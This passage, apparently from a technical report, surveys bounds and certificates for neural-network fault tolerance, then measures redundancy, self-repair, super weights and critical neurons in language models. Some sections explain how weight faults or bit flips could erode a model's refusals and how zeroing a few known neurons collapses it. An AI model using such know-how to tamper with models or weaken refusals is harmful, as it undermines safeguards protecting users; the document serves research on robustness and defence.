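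Smaller weights improve the bound but also limit what the network can compute. With weights of at most 0.002, each layer halves the error, and a fault in the first layer changes the output by at most 0.000004. But each layer also halves the differences between inputs. If the network has 1,000 inputs and all of them change from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most 0.002, so the network gives nearly the same output for every input. Keeping each layer's error factor close to 1 would avoid both extremes, but training would have to find accurate weights under that constraint. A majority gate avoids this tradeoff because it responds weakly to a few wrong inputs and strongly when the majority changes. A bound based on K misses this difference because it is calculated as if every neuron always responded at its steepest.

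### Random crashes

Worst-case bounds are pessimistic for accidental failures, which seldom hit the most important neurons together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, therefore replaced the largest weight in the bound with the average size of the weights. For one layer with outputs up to 1, if every set of N_fail neurons is equally likely to crash, the average added error is at most N_fail · w_avg. With an average weight of 0.002, an allowed error of 0.08 covers 40 random crashes instead of eight. But this limits only the average over crashes and inputs, so the error could still reach 0.8 in a tenth of all cases.

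They extended the bound to deep networks by multiplying the average weights of successive layers, which is not valid in general because large weights can lie along a single path. Consider two layers of ten ReLU neurons, where K = 1. One neuron in the first layer, which normally outputs 1, feeds one neuron in the second, which feeds the output. Both connections have weight 1, and all other weights between the layers and to the output are 0. The averages are 0.01 and 0.1, so for one random crash in the first layer the formula gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01. The crash actually hits the connected neuron one time in ten and then removes the whole signal, so the average error is 0.1. The deep version is therefore better understood as an estimate than a guarantee.

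The formula worked well as an estimate on the small networks El Mhamdi and colleagues tested. One had a single layer of 48 neurons and recognized handwritten digits. They tried every combination of up to five crashes on 60,000 images, which took about 10¹¹ runs and two months, and found that the formula safely predicted the average error. In a separate test on random ReLU networks, the error on the worst input was about 100 times the average over inputs. They also tried to make networks more robust by lowering K, but with K close to zero, training still failed after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

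In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that even approximating the average damage to within a constant error is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all networks is unlikely to exist. They then found an approximation for a restricted class. Each neuron crashes independently with a probability p of at most about one in a thousand, and every layer has at least about a hundred neurons. Neighboring neurons must also compute similar things, so that a wider network is a finer-grained version of the same smooth function. Crashes are then rare and individually small, and their effects nearly add up. If a crash of neuron i changes the output by g_i, as estimated from the slope of the output, then for crashes in one layer

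mean error ≈ p Σ g_i and variance ≈ p Σ g_i².

Calculating these takes about as long as running the network once.

The variance of the error depends on how evenly the output draws on the network's neurons. Suppose each neuron crashes independently with probability p = 0.001, and the output is the average of 1,000 neurons that all output 1. Crashes then lower the output by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the output instead copies a single neuron, the mean error is the same but the standard deviation is 0.032, because the output drops from 1 to 0 one time in a thousand.

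Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, turns the variance into a probabilistic guarantee. In the first case, it shows that the error reaches 0.011 at most 1% of the time. This bound is very loose, since the true probability is about one in a hundred million. But once the failure probability is below one-third, taking the median output of several copies of the network makes that probability fall exponentially with the number of copies. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers asked for at most a 0.001% chance that crashes would raise the loss, the measure of error used in training, by more than 0.009. Their algorithm chose 500 neurons for the first layer and 20 copies of the network.

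The guarantee requires the copies to fail independently, and in its basic form it covers one input at a time. The size of the neglected terms depends on how sharply the smooth function can bend, which has to be established for each network. ReLU is not smooth, so the theorem does not cover it. In experiments, the method still predicted the magnitude of the error in VGG16, a large image-recognition network that uses ReLU.

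### Why transformers do not fit the assumptions

A transformer violates several of these assumptions, starting with the assumption that signals have a modest limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports an internal value of 148,480 in an ordinary transformer with 145 million weights, run on 393,000 tokens. Clipping every signal at a fixed level would restore the assumption, but the level would have to be high enough to leave the model's normal values unchanged.

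Transformers also have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. If a neuron in a block crashes, the block's input still reaches the next block, but so do any errors already in that input. If each block can add a new error up to a tenth as large as the one it receives, the total error can grow by a factor of up to 1.1 per block, or about 14,000 over 100 blocks.

Between these steps, normalization rescales each list of numbers to a standard size. This limits how large an error can be but may spread it to the other numbers. For example, a fault might change one number to 100,000 in a list of 4,096 numbers that were all of size 1. A common form of normalization divides every number by the square root of the list's average square, which is now about 1,560. The 4,095 correct numbers shrink to about 0.0006 and have almost no effect on the next operation.

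Attention is harder still, because Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite K if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a position with the number q attends to two others that hold r and −r, with attention scores qr and −qr. The result is r · tanh(qr). Since tanh is an S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero, the slope of the result at q = 0 is r², which is 100 for r = 10 and a million for r = 1,000.

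Normalization keeps attention's inputs within a limited range, so K is finite in practice, but it can be large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proved that for such inputs K grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, and that it can grow that fast at realistic lengths. A text of 10,000 tokens can therefore make attention ten times as sensitive as a text of 100. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still lists only local bounds for standard attention, which hold near a given input or within a limited range.

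Newhouse and colleagues tried to train transformers with a small Lipschitz constant for the whole network. They modified attention and the residual connections, removed normalization and limited the size of the weights throughout training. Their bounds cover changes to the input, but they are also relevant to faults, because an error in one layer changes the input to the layers after it. A model with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The largest internal value they measured in that model was 160, so it operates far from its theoretical worst case.

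*TAO* (2025) also finds that actual rounding errors in single transformer operations are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than their theoretical limits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injects computation faults into three language models and finds that the early and middle layers often dampen the errors, while faults in the last layers reach the output with little correction. When errors can grow from layer to layer, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's formula instead assigns the largest bounds to the earliest faults. Engineers who protected only the layers with the largest bounds might therefore protect the wrong ones.

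Recent theory has not closed this gap. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) models how rounding errors travel from layer to layer. The predicted risk correlated with the actual error in all 18 test runs on the language model GPT-2. It indicates where protection helps most, but does not put an upper limit on the damage.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a theorem about random changes to all of a transformer's weights, with discouraging implications for fault tolerance. If the transformer is wide enough for its depth, the altered model very probably has some input bits that hardly affect its output when inputs are long. Parity depends on every bit, so a transformer of fixed size that computes parity would very probably no longer compute it reliably after such changes. The theorem doesn't compare the altered model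 with the original, and it doesn't cover crashed neurons or changes that an attacker chooses.

### From a small error to a safe answer

Suppose that someone did prove a good bound for a language model, so that no allowed fault changes the score of any possible next token by more than η. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A fault can therefore multiply the probability of any token by at most e^(2η), with one factor of e^η from the token's own score and another from the total. An answer of T tokens becomes at most e^(2ηT) times as likely. The same factor applies to any set of answers of up to T tokens, so

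P(harmful answer, with faults) ≤ e^(2ηT) · P(harmful answer, intact).

This inequality would protect refusals without a definition of which answers are harmful, because it holds for every definition. It assumes that the model samples tokens according to their probabilities rather than always picking the top-scoring one.

But the guarantee is useful only if the score error η is extremely small. For answers of 500 tokens and η = 0.001, the factor is e, so a one-in-a-million risk rises to at most 2.7 in a million. For η = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Keeping the same factor for an answer ten times as long requires an error ten times smaller. With a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, even a disturbance at the model's input would have to be smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁷ to guarantee η = 0.001, and the 32-bit format can't represent a nonzero number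 that small.

Bounds on average error provide even less protection, because harmful answers are rare. A fault that made a model comply with one dangerous request in a thousand could leave its average error on ordinary text almost unchanged. McCourt and colleagues measured average error in predicting web text and did not test refusals. They found that faults make the predictions of ordinarily trained models more random, much as raising the temperature does, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If a model begins a refusal with probability 99.9% and the only alternative is to comply, doubling the temperature raises the chance of complying from 0.1% to about 3%. Rescaling the model's token scores can undo this effect, but they also found that faults scramble the scores in ways that no rescaling can reverse.

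However, the size of an output error does not always reflect how dangerous it is. A limit on output error would rule out a fault that turns every answer into harmless gibberish, but might allow one that slightly lowers the scores of the words that begin a refusal, which could lead the model to answer a harmful request.

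## Certifying one trained network against altered weights

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's formula gives the same bound for all networks with the same layer sizes, largest weights and activation function. A certificate can be much tighter because it uses every weight of one network and a particular input. A program that computes certificates takes a trained network, an input or a small region of inputs, and a set of permitted weight changes. It tries to prove that no permitted change alters the network's decision, or else to find one that does, called a counterexample. Programs that rely on approximations may do neither, and then return "unknown".

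### Carrying intervals through the layers

Interval propagation calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Suppose every weight of a neuron may move by up to δ. The weight that multiplies the input y_i then changes the product by at most δ|y_i|, so the neuron's sum moves by at most

δ Σ |y_i|.

With δ = 0.001 and 1,000 inputs of size 1, the sum can change by up to 1. From the second layer on, both the inputs and the weights are uncertain, so the intervals widen further.

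A small example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two output scores, A and B. The network chooses the label with the higher score. For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5,

h₁ = ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂) = 1.0
h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + x₂) = 0.3
A = h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 1.15
B = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 0.65

If every weight can move by up to 0.1, each hidden sum moves by at most 0.15, because the inputs have a total size of 1.5. h₁ then lies between 0.85 and 1.15, and h₂ between 0.15 and 0.45. The lowest weights and lowest hidden values give the lowest possible A, 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.825. In the same way, A is at most 1.535, and B lies between 0.40 and 0.96. The intervals have widened from 0.3 in the hidden layer to 0.71 for A and 0.56 for B. The ranges for A and B overlap, so this calculation cannot rule out that B wins.

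In fact B cannot exceed A. A falls to 0.825 only if h₁ is 0.85, while B rises to 0.96 only if h₁ is 1.15, and h₁ cannot be both. Bounding the difference A − B directly avoids this problem. The difference is at least (0.9 − 0.6)h₁ + (0.4 − 0.6)h₂, or 0.3h₁ − 0.2h₂, which is never below 0.165. This proves that the label is safe for δ = 0.1. For δ = 0.2 the label can change, because h₁ can drop to 0.7 while h₂ rises to 0.6, and the altered output weights then give A = 0.74 and B = 0.91.

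Better methods therefore express bounds as formulas in quantities computed earlier, so that shared uncertainty can cancel. Weng and colleagues produced an early certificate of this general kind in 2020. They computed regions around a network's weights within which its prediction cannot change, as *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) recounts.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a general verification tool that includes a much newer method, ModelStar. ModelStar represents the possible values of a layer as a central point plus a sum of fixed directions, with linear limits on how far each direction can extend. Altered weights add directions, which ModelStar carries through the later layers. The researchers tested it on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with five hidden layers and about 1.6 million weights, altering one layer at a time.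 In one test, each of the 65,536 weights in a layer could change by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, which is about the error from rounding to eight bits. ModelStar proved that the label could not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for the method of Weng and colleagues. Labels without a proof may or may not be safe. Altering a wider layer, or several layers at once, adds many more directions and slows the calculation considerably.

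### Flipped bits in quantized networks

Rounding errors change many weights slightly, but a flipped bit can change one weight a lot. Many devices run quantized networks, which store each weight as a small integer, often eight bits long. The integer counts steps, and the step size is set so that the largest weight in the layer is 127 steps. In the usual format the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps, for example from 85 to −43. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, flipping the top bit changes a weight by about 0.504, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.004.

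Even the worst of these flips is mild compared with a flipped exponent bit in the 32-bit format. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrate on quantized networks in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, arguing that an attacker can almost always break unquantized ones. In their fault model, the attacker flips up to four bits in any one parameter (a weight or a bias). An 8-bit parameter can take 162 wrong values this way, so a network with 129,900 parameters has about 21 million altered versions.

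The program BFAVerifier checks all the wrong values of a parameter together. It finds a range that contains them and splits the range at zero, because knowing the parameter's sign makes the bounds tighter. It then carries upper and lower bounds through the network, allowing the parameter any value in the range. If these bounds do not prove the decision safe, the program halves the range and tries again, continuing down to single values if necessary.

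If any parameters still lack a proof, BFAVerifier writes the whole question for them as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables select one wrong value of one parameter. A standard solver then either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Given enough time, this settles every case for ReLU networks. For sigmoid networks, only the bounds are available, so some cases may stay unknown.

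Treating the wrong values together saves a great deal of time. On a sample of parameters from 8-bit networks, the bounds took about 15 hours on a graphics card, compared with 488 hours for analyzing each altered network separately. Zhang and colleagues then checked every parameter of several networks, with a limit of one hour per case:

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved safe | Counterexample | Undecided |
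|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, six small networks, one flip | 8,280 to 52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 100 | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, five hidden layers of 100 | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, six hidden layers of 50 | about 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The first row covers 8-bit networks on exact images. The rows for larger digit networks include 4-bit and 8-bit versions, up to four flips, and small regions around each image. For these networks, computing the bounds took about 12 minutes for an exact image and 34 minutes for a region, not counting any solver time.

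A network can fail even when nearly all its parameters are safe, because one unsafe parameter is enough. In the smallest digit network, 99.7% of parameters were provably safe on average, but every one of the 20 images had a counterexample. Safety did not consistently rise or fall with network size. The network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons passed on all 20 images, but the one with five such layers failed on all 20.

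The collision-avoidance networks are the most safety-relevant case. They advise an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or report that there is no conflict. Zhang and colleagues chose only properties that the intact networks provably satisfied, yet in 133 of 165 cases a fault in a single parameter could make the network violate the property. The method proved the property safe from such faults in 14 cases, 13 of which concern one property, that the network should report no conflict in a certain range of situations. The method worked here, since a counterexample is as definite a result as a proof, but it mostly showed that these networks are not safe against the faults.

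BFAVerifier also lists the parameters it cannot prove safe. If engineers protected all of these, for instance with stronger error correction, the proof would cover any fault in the remaining ones. That could add much less overhead than protecting the whole memory, though the list may differ for another region of inputs.

The guarantee covers only one faulty parameter. The network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave checking them efficiently to future work. They also analyzed networks with up to six million parameters, but checked only a random sample of parameters in each layer, so these results do not certify the whole network.

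### Why many altered weights are harder than altered inputs

Most verification programs were built for altered inputs. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that they cannot, in general, be extended to altered weights by treating the weights as extra variables. With fixed weights and a fixed set of active neurons, a ReLU network is linear in its input, so a solver for linear constraints can handle it. If the weights of two successive layers are unknown, the output contains products of unknowns, such as w₂w₁x, and the constraints are no longer linear.

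The question then becomes whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than the NP-complete ones that mixed-integer solvers address. Wurm proves that certifying a network against altered weights can be as hard as any such polynomial problem, even if the network has no activation function. The same holds when each weight can move only within a narrow interval that shrinks as the network grows, so building analog chips to tighter tolerances does not, in general, make certification easier.

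Bit flips avoid this difficulty because a flipped parameter has only finitely many possible values. Once a program picks one, the weights are fixed again and the remaining problem is linear. Zhang and colleagues prove that their bit-flip problem is NP-complete, which is still hard, but solvers can handle it for small networks.

Wurm's proof also relies on networks that use some stored weights in two places. Convolutional networks reuse weights this way, as do transformers, which apply the same weights to every token. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when each weight is used once, or when only one weight can vary within an interval.

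These are worst-case results, so the difficult networks might be contrived ones that training never produces. Under a standard assumption about the limits of randomized algorithms, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that adding a little random noise to the parameters does not remove the difficulty, even for the simpler problem of altered inputs. No exact method can be fast on every network, even when its running time is averaged over the noise. Trained networks could still be easier to verify than these theorems suggest, but nobody has proved that they are.

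### A majority vote under random noise

Random smoothing gets around these difficulties by changing the decision that has to be certified. An engineer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, runs the network, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed decision is the majority decision of the noisy copies. If a copy decides "yes" with probability p, greater than 1/2, then the majority stays "yes" under any weight change of Euclidean length less than

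R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. According to *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021), the formula comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who derived it in 2019 for altered inputs. The same formula applies to altered weights.

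In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud centered on the original weights. A tamperer who changes the weights by a length r moves the center of the cloud by r. The worst case for a given p is that all the "yes" copies lie on one side of a flat boundary and the tamperer moves the center straight toward it. The boundary is then σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original center. After the move, a copy still outputs "yes" with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as r is less than R. The argument doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it also holds for transformers.

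For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.023. If the tamperer moves the weights by half of R, at least 88% of the copies still decide "yes", and a vote among a hundred copies will almost certainly be right. If the weights move by nearly R, the majority can be so slim that a vote among a limited number of copies may fail.

Since p is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all output "yes", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.025. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), a radius of 4σ, here 0.04, takes about 100,000 samples.

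The radius limits the change in all weights together. A tamperer could change one weight by 0.023 or each of a million weights by 0.000023. By comparison, the noise added to a million weights has a length of about 10, so a network can withstand random changes hundreds of times longer than the chosen changes its certificate covers. Chosen changes really are more harmful, so this gap is not just a weakness of the proof. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an image generator carrying a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership. Random changes of size 0.009 noticeably reduced detection of the watermark, but a change of only 0.0003 in the worst direction was enough to do so.

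### Who adds the noise and counts the votes

The theorem covers only the smoothed decision, not the network's ordinary output. A tamperer who can reach the program that adds the noise and counts the votes can switch it off or make it always report "yes", so that program must run somewhere the tamperer cannot reach. The random-number generator must also be out of reach, because the formula fails if someone can predict or bias the noise.

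Watermarks fit this requirement well. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, trained an image classifier to give prearranged wrong labels to a secret set of images. A high score on those images is evidence that someone copied the network. To check a suspect network, the owner adds the noise to copies of its weights and uses their median score. The thief may have altered the weights beforehand but takes no part in the test.

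Their certificate gives a lower limit on this median. For a change of length σ, for example, the limit is the 16th percentile of the original noisy scores, so if 84% of the noisy copies originally scored at least 90%, the median after tampering is still at least 90%. Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, whereas an earlier exact method for certifying watermarks reached only 150 hidden neurons.

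Smoothing can't protect the refusals of a language model that someone has downloaded, because they can run it without noise or votes. It could help on a company's server if an attacker could flip bits in the memory holding the weights but not interfere with the voting program. The server would not need to know the requests in advance. If noisy copies of the current weights refuse a request with probability p, the smoothed version of the intact model would refuse it too, provided the change to the weights has length less than σΦ⁻¹(p). But every request would take hundreds or thousands of runs, and a trusted grader would have to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

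### How far certificates are from language models

The largest model with a certificate against altered weights appears to be Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator whose main network has about 860 million weights. Qi and colleagues watermarked it by training it to produce pictures that look normal to people but that a private classifier assigns to the wrong class. With noise of about 0.01 per weight, the certificate covers weight changes up to about 1.5 times the noise level, or roughly 0.015 in length. In tests, the watermark remained detectable more than 96% of the time after deliberately chosen changes of length 0.8, but the proof covers only the much smaller changes. The certificate concerns ownership, not whether the generator makes harmful pictures.

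For a language model, even a radius of 0.023 would cover very little. Suppose its weights are typically 0.02 in size and a neuron has 4,096 outgoing weights. A crash of that neuron is equivalent to setting them all to zero, a change of length 1.28, which is about 55 times the radius. A larger σ would extend the radius, but the noisy copies would still have to produce sensible outputs, and noise of 0.01 is already half the size of the typical weight assumed here.

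Bit-flip certificates allow larger changes but do not scale to large networks. As a network grows, there are more parameters to check, and each one takes longer to check. If the time per parameter grew only in proportion to the network's size, the 12 minutes needed to certify a digit-recognition network would become roughly 100,000 years on one graphics card for a model with eight billion parameters. That would cover only a single faulty parameter and the next token after a single prompt. The bounds would also have to work for attention. Tumlin and colleagues' tool does not yet handle attention or models that generate text token by token.

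Sampling makes it feasible to check larger networks but does not guarantee their worst-case behavior. Tumlin and colleagues also offer a sampling mode, which they tested on an object detector with altered images. With 99.9% confidence, its result holds for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

Some safety certificates for language models cover altered prompts rather than altered weights. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyzes a defense against text added to a prompt to get past the model's refusals. The defense randomly changes characters in the prompt. Its guarantee assumes that changing at least a certain number of characters in the added text disables the attack with high probability, which developers have to estimate from tests.

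Researchers still measure a language model's resistance to altered weights instead of proving it. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 language models with downloadable weights against nine kinds of tampering and scores how harmful and how capable each model is afterward.

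## The redundancy that ordinary training produces

Proofs and certificates do not yet cover language models, so only experiments can show how much damage one survives. Many models still predict text well after losing a whole layer, yet zeroing a single weight can make a model with seven billion weights output gibberish. The redundancy is surprising because most developers do not train for fault tolerance. Training normally computes the loss with every component working, so a second copy of a neuron that already does its job leaves the loss unchanged and uses capacity that could have learned something else.

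### Where overlap comes from

Networks usually have more neurons than they need, so some may carry similar signals. Most training recipes also penalize the sum of the squared weights, which is called weight decay. If two neurons already carry the same signal, a later neuron can read it from one of them with weight 1, at a penalty of 1, or from both with weight 1/2 each, at a penalty of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Weight decay therefore encourages the network to use both. But it doesn't encourage the network to create the second neuron, because that neuron's own incoming weights add to the penalty.

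Dropout rewards overlap more directly. At every training step, it sets each neuron's output to zero with probability p and divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p to keep the average right. If the network's output is Σ w_i y_i and the loss is the squared error, these random deletions add

p/(1 − p) · Σ (w_i y_i)²

to the average loss. With p = 0.1, one neuron that contributes 1 to the output adds 0.11, while ten neurons that contribute 0.1 each add only 0.011. Gaussian noise in the neurons' outputs has a similar effect, since it adds σ² Σ w_i².

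McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Hydra Effect* that, even without deliberate noise, some training updates may damage a component, so networks that can cope with the damage do better. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is only a conjecture.

Residual connections help in a different way. If two blocks F₁ and F₂ were linear, a network with residual connections would turn the input x into

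x + F₁x + F₂x + F₂F₁x,

which is a sum over four routes. Deleting F₁ leaves x + F₂x. Without residual connections, the output would be F₂F₁x alone, and a crash of F₁ would remove all of it. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ routes, and losing one block closes half of them. McGrath and colleagues cite research on image-recognition networks that found such networks behave much like collections of shallower ones. Real blocks are not linear, however, and the remaining routes don't necessarily do the same job as the lost ones.

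A layer may also be dispensable because it does very little. Normalization gives each block an input of standard size, but the running total to which the block adds its output grows with depth. An output of size 1 changes a total of size 10 by 10%, but a total of size 100 by only 1%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that the deeper layers of modern language models pass their input on almost unchanged for this reason. The network can lose such a layer without others compensating for it, but the layer provides no backup if others fail.

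### Removing weights and layers

Much of the evidence on redundancy comes from pruning, which means deleting a model's weights or layers so that it takes less compute to run. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a finding that developers can delete the smallest 30 to 50% of a model's weights without retraining, but that performance collapses quickly beyond a certain point. Deleting the smallest weights does the least damage, but random deletions can be harmless too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a control experiment in which deleting random weights, matched in number and size to those targeted in the main experiment, did not change general ability.

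Researchers often measure the damage from removing whole layers by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers from GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers and a perplexity of 19.2. Removing one layer raised perplexity by 5.1 to 6.5%, depending on the layer. Removing two raised it by 11.8%, and removing three raised it by 22.3%, which is more than the 17% total of the three separate increases. Each removal changes the input to later layers, which makes the next removal more harmful.

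These layers were favorable choices. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed four layers, an eighth of the total, from a Mistral model. Across three random selections of layers, perplexity ranged from 8.7 to 134.7. Removing four layers from the end gave a perplexity of 62 for Mistral and 2,467 for a Qwen model. The number of missing layers is therefore a poor predictor of the damage.

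The damage also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues removed layers from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured how much it gained from longer chains of reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens. With one layer removed, longer reasoning still helped. With two or three removed, accuracy fell sharply and extra tokens hardly helped, even though the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge declined only gradually. Losing just one layer badly impaired a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B. On one problem, it found the correct prime, 17, and then repeated the same statement about divisibility until it reached the token limit.

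Retraining the damaged Qwen model on 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also describes a gap that remains after retraining on a realistic budget.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly affected the prediction of the current token but had little effect on predictions of later tokens. The experiment held the text fixed, so a wrong prediction could not cause later errors. The later layers may therefore matter more for long reasoning than this result suggests.

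### Self-repair

Researchers who study how models compute their answers often ablate, or remove, a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what depended on it. They found that later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

A transformer calculates its token scores from a list of numbers that is the sum of contributions from all its components. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component adds directly to the score of a given token, and use this to measure how much later components compensate when one is removed. Suppose an attention head, one of several units working in parallel in an attention layer, adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If the rest of the model stayed the same, removing the head would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*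 (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this example to define self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues had earlier studied self-repair in a language model with seven billion weights that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output for a different prompt. At the middle layers, self-repair made up for about 70% of the lost score. In one case, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading token also lowered it less.

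Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models and measured the effect on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Normalization causes part of the effect. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the final list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head makes the remaining numbers grow by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate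 that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. But normalization multiplies all scores by the same factor, so it can't restore the correct token's lead if another token has overtaken it.

Self-repair can also appear when a later component had been partly cancelling the removed one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% self-repair, although no component has taken over the head's work. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair that follows removal of the three name-copying heads to two heads that normally lower the scores of words the model is already predicting.

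Other heads in that task act as backups and start copying the name themselves. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct what is still wrong in the model's answer so far, so that a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. When they fed one head in GPT-2 Medium an amplified version of its own output, the head contributed less, which supports this idea. However, heads with more basic jobs, such as finding the previous token, didn't seem to have backups.

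### Single weights and small groups of neurons

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, close to guessing. Zeroing 7,000 other weights, including some larger ones, lowered average accuracy only to 69.2%. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, but without the single weight its top prediction is "the", at 9%. Yu and colleagues call such weights super weights and found between one and six in each model they list.

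Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 using the published locations. All five models they tested this way collapsed, including Mistral-7B after losing one weight and Llama-3-8B after losing three. They had no published locations for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights instead, which had almost no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the test only shows that size is a poor way to find them. Yu and colleagues look for unusually large values entering and leaving a layer, and Subramanian and colleagues did not try that method on the second five models.

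Whole neurons can be just as critical. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input, ranked the neurons by how strongly they reacted, and zeroed them, starting with the strongest, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to 22,400. In three models of about this size, zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports the same contrast in models that process images as well as text.

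Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical neurons in two Llama models:

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The four neurons are redundant, since any one of them is nearly enough. If each crashed independently with probability 0.001, all four would fail together once in a trillion cases. But an attacker who knows which four they are can zero them all.

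The location of the damage can matter even when many weights are missing. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), zeroing 103.5 million weights of one type in the first half of Gemma-3-1B reduced its answers to punctuation. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights produced answers about 36 times as long as those.

### Why so much depends on so little

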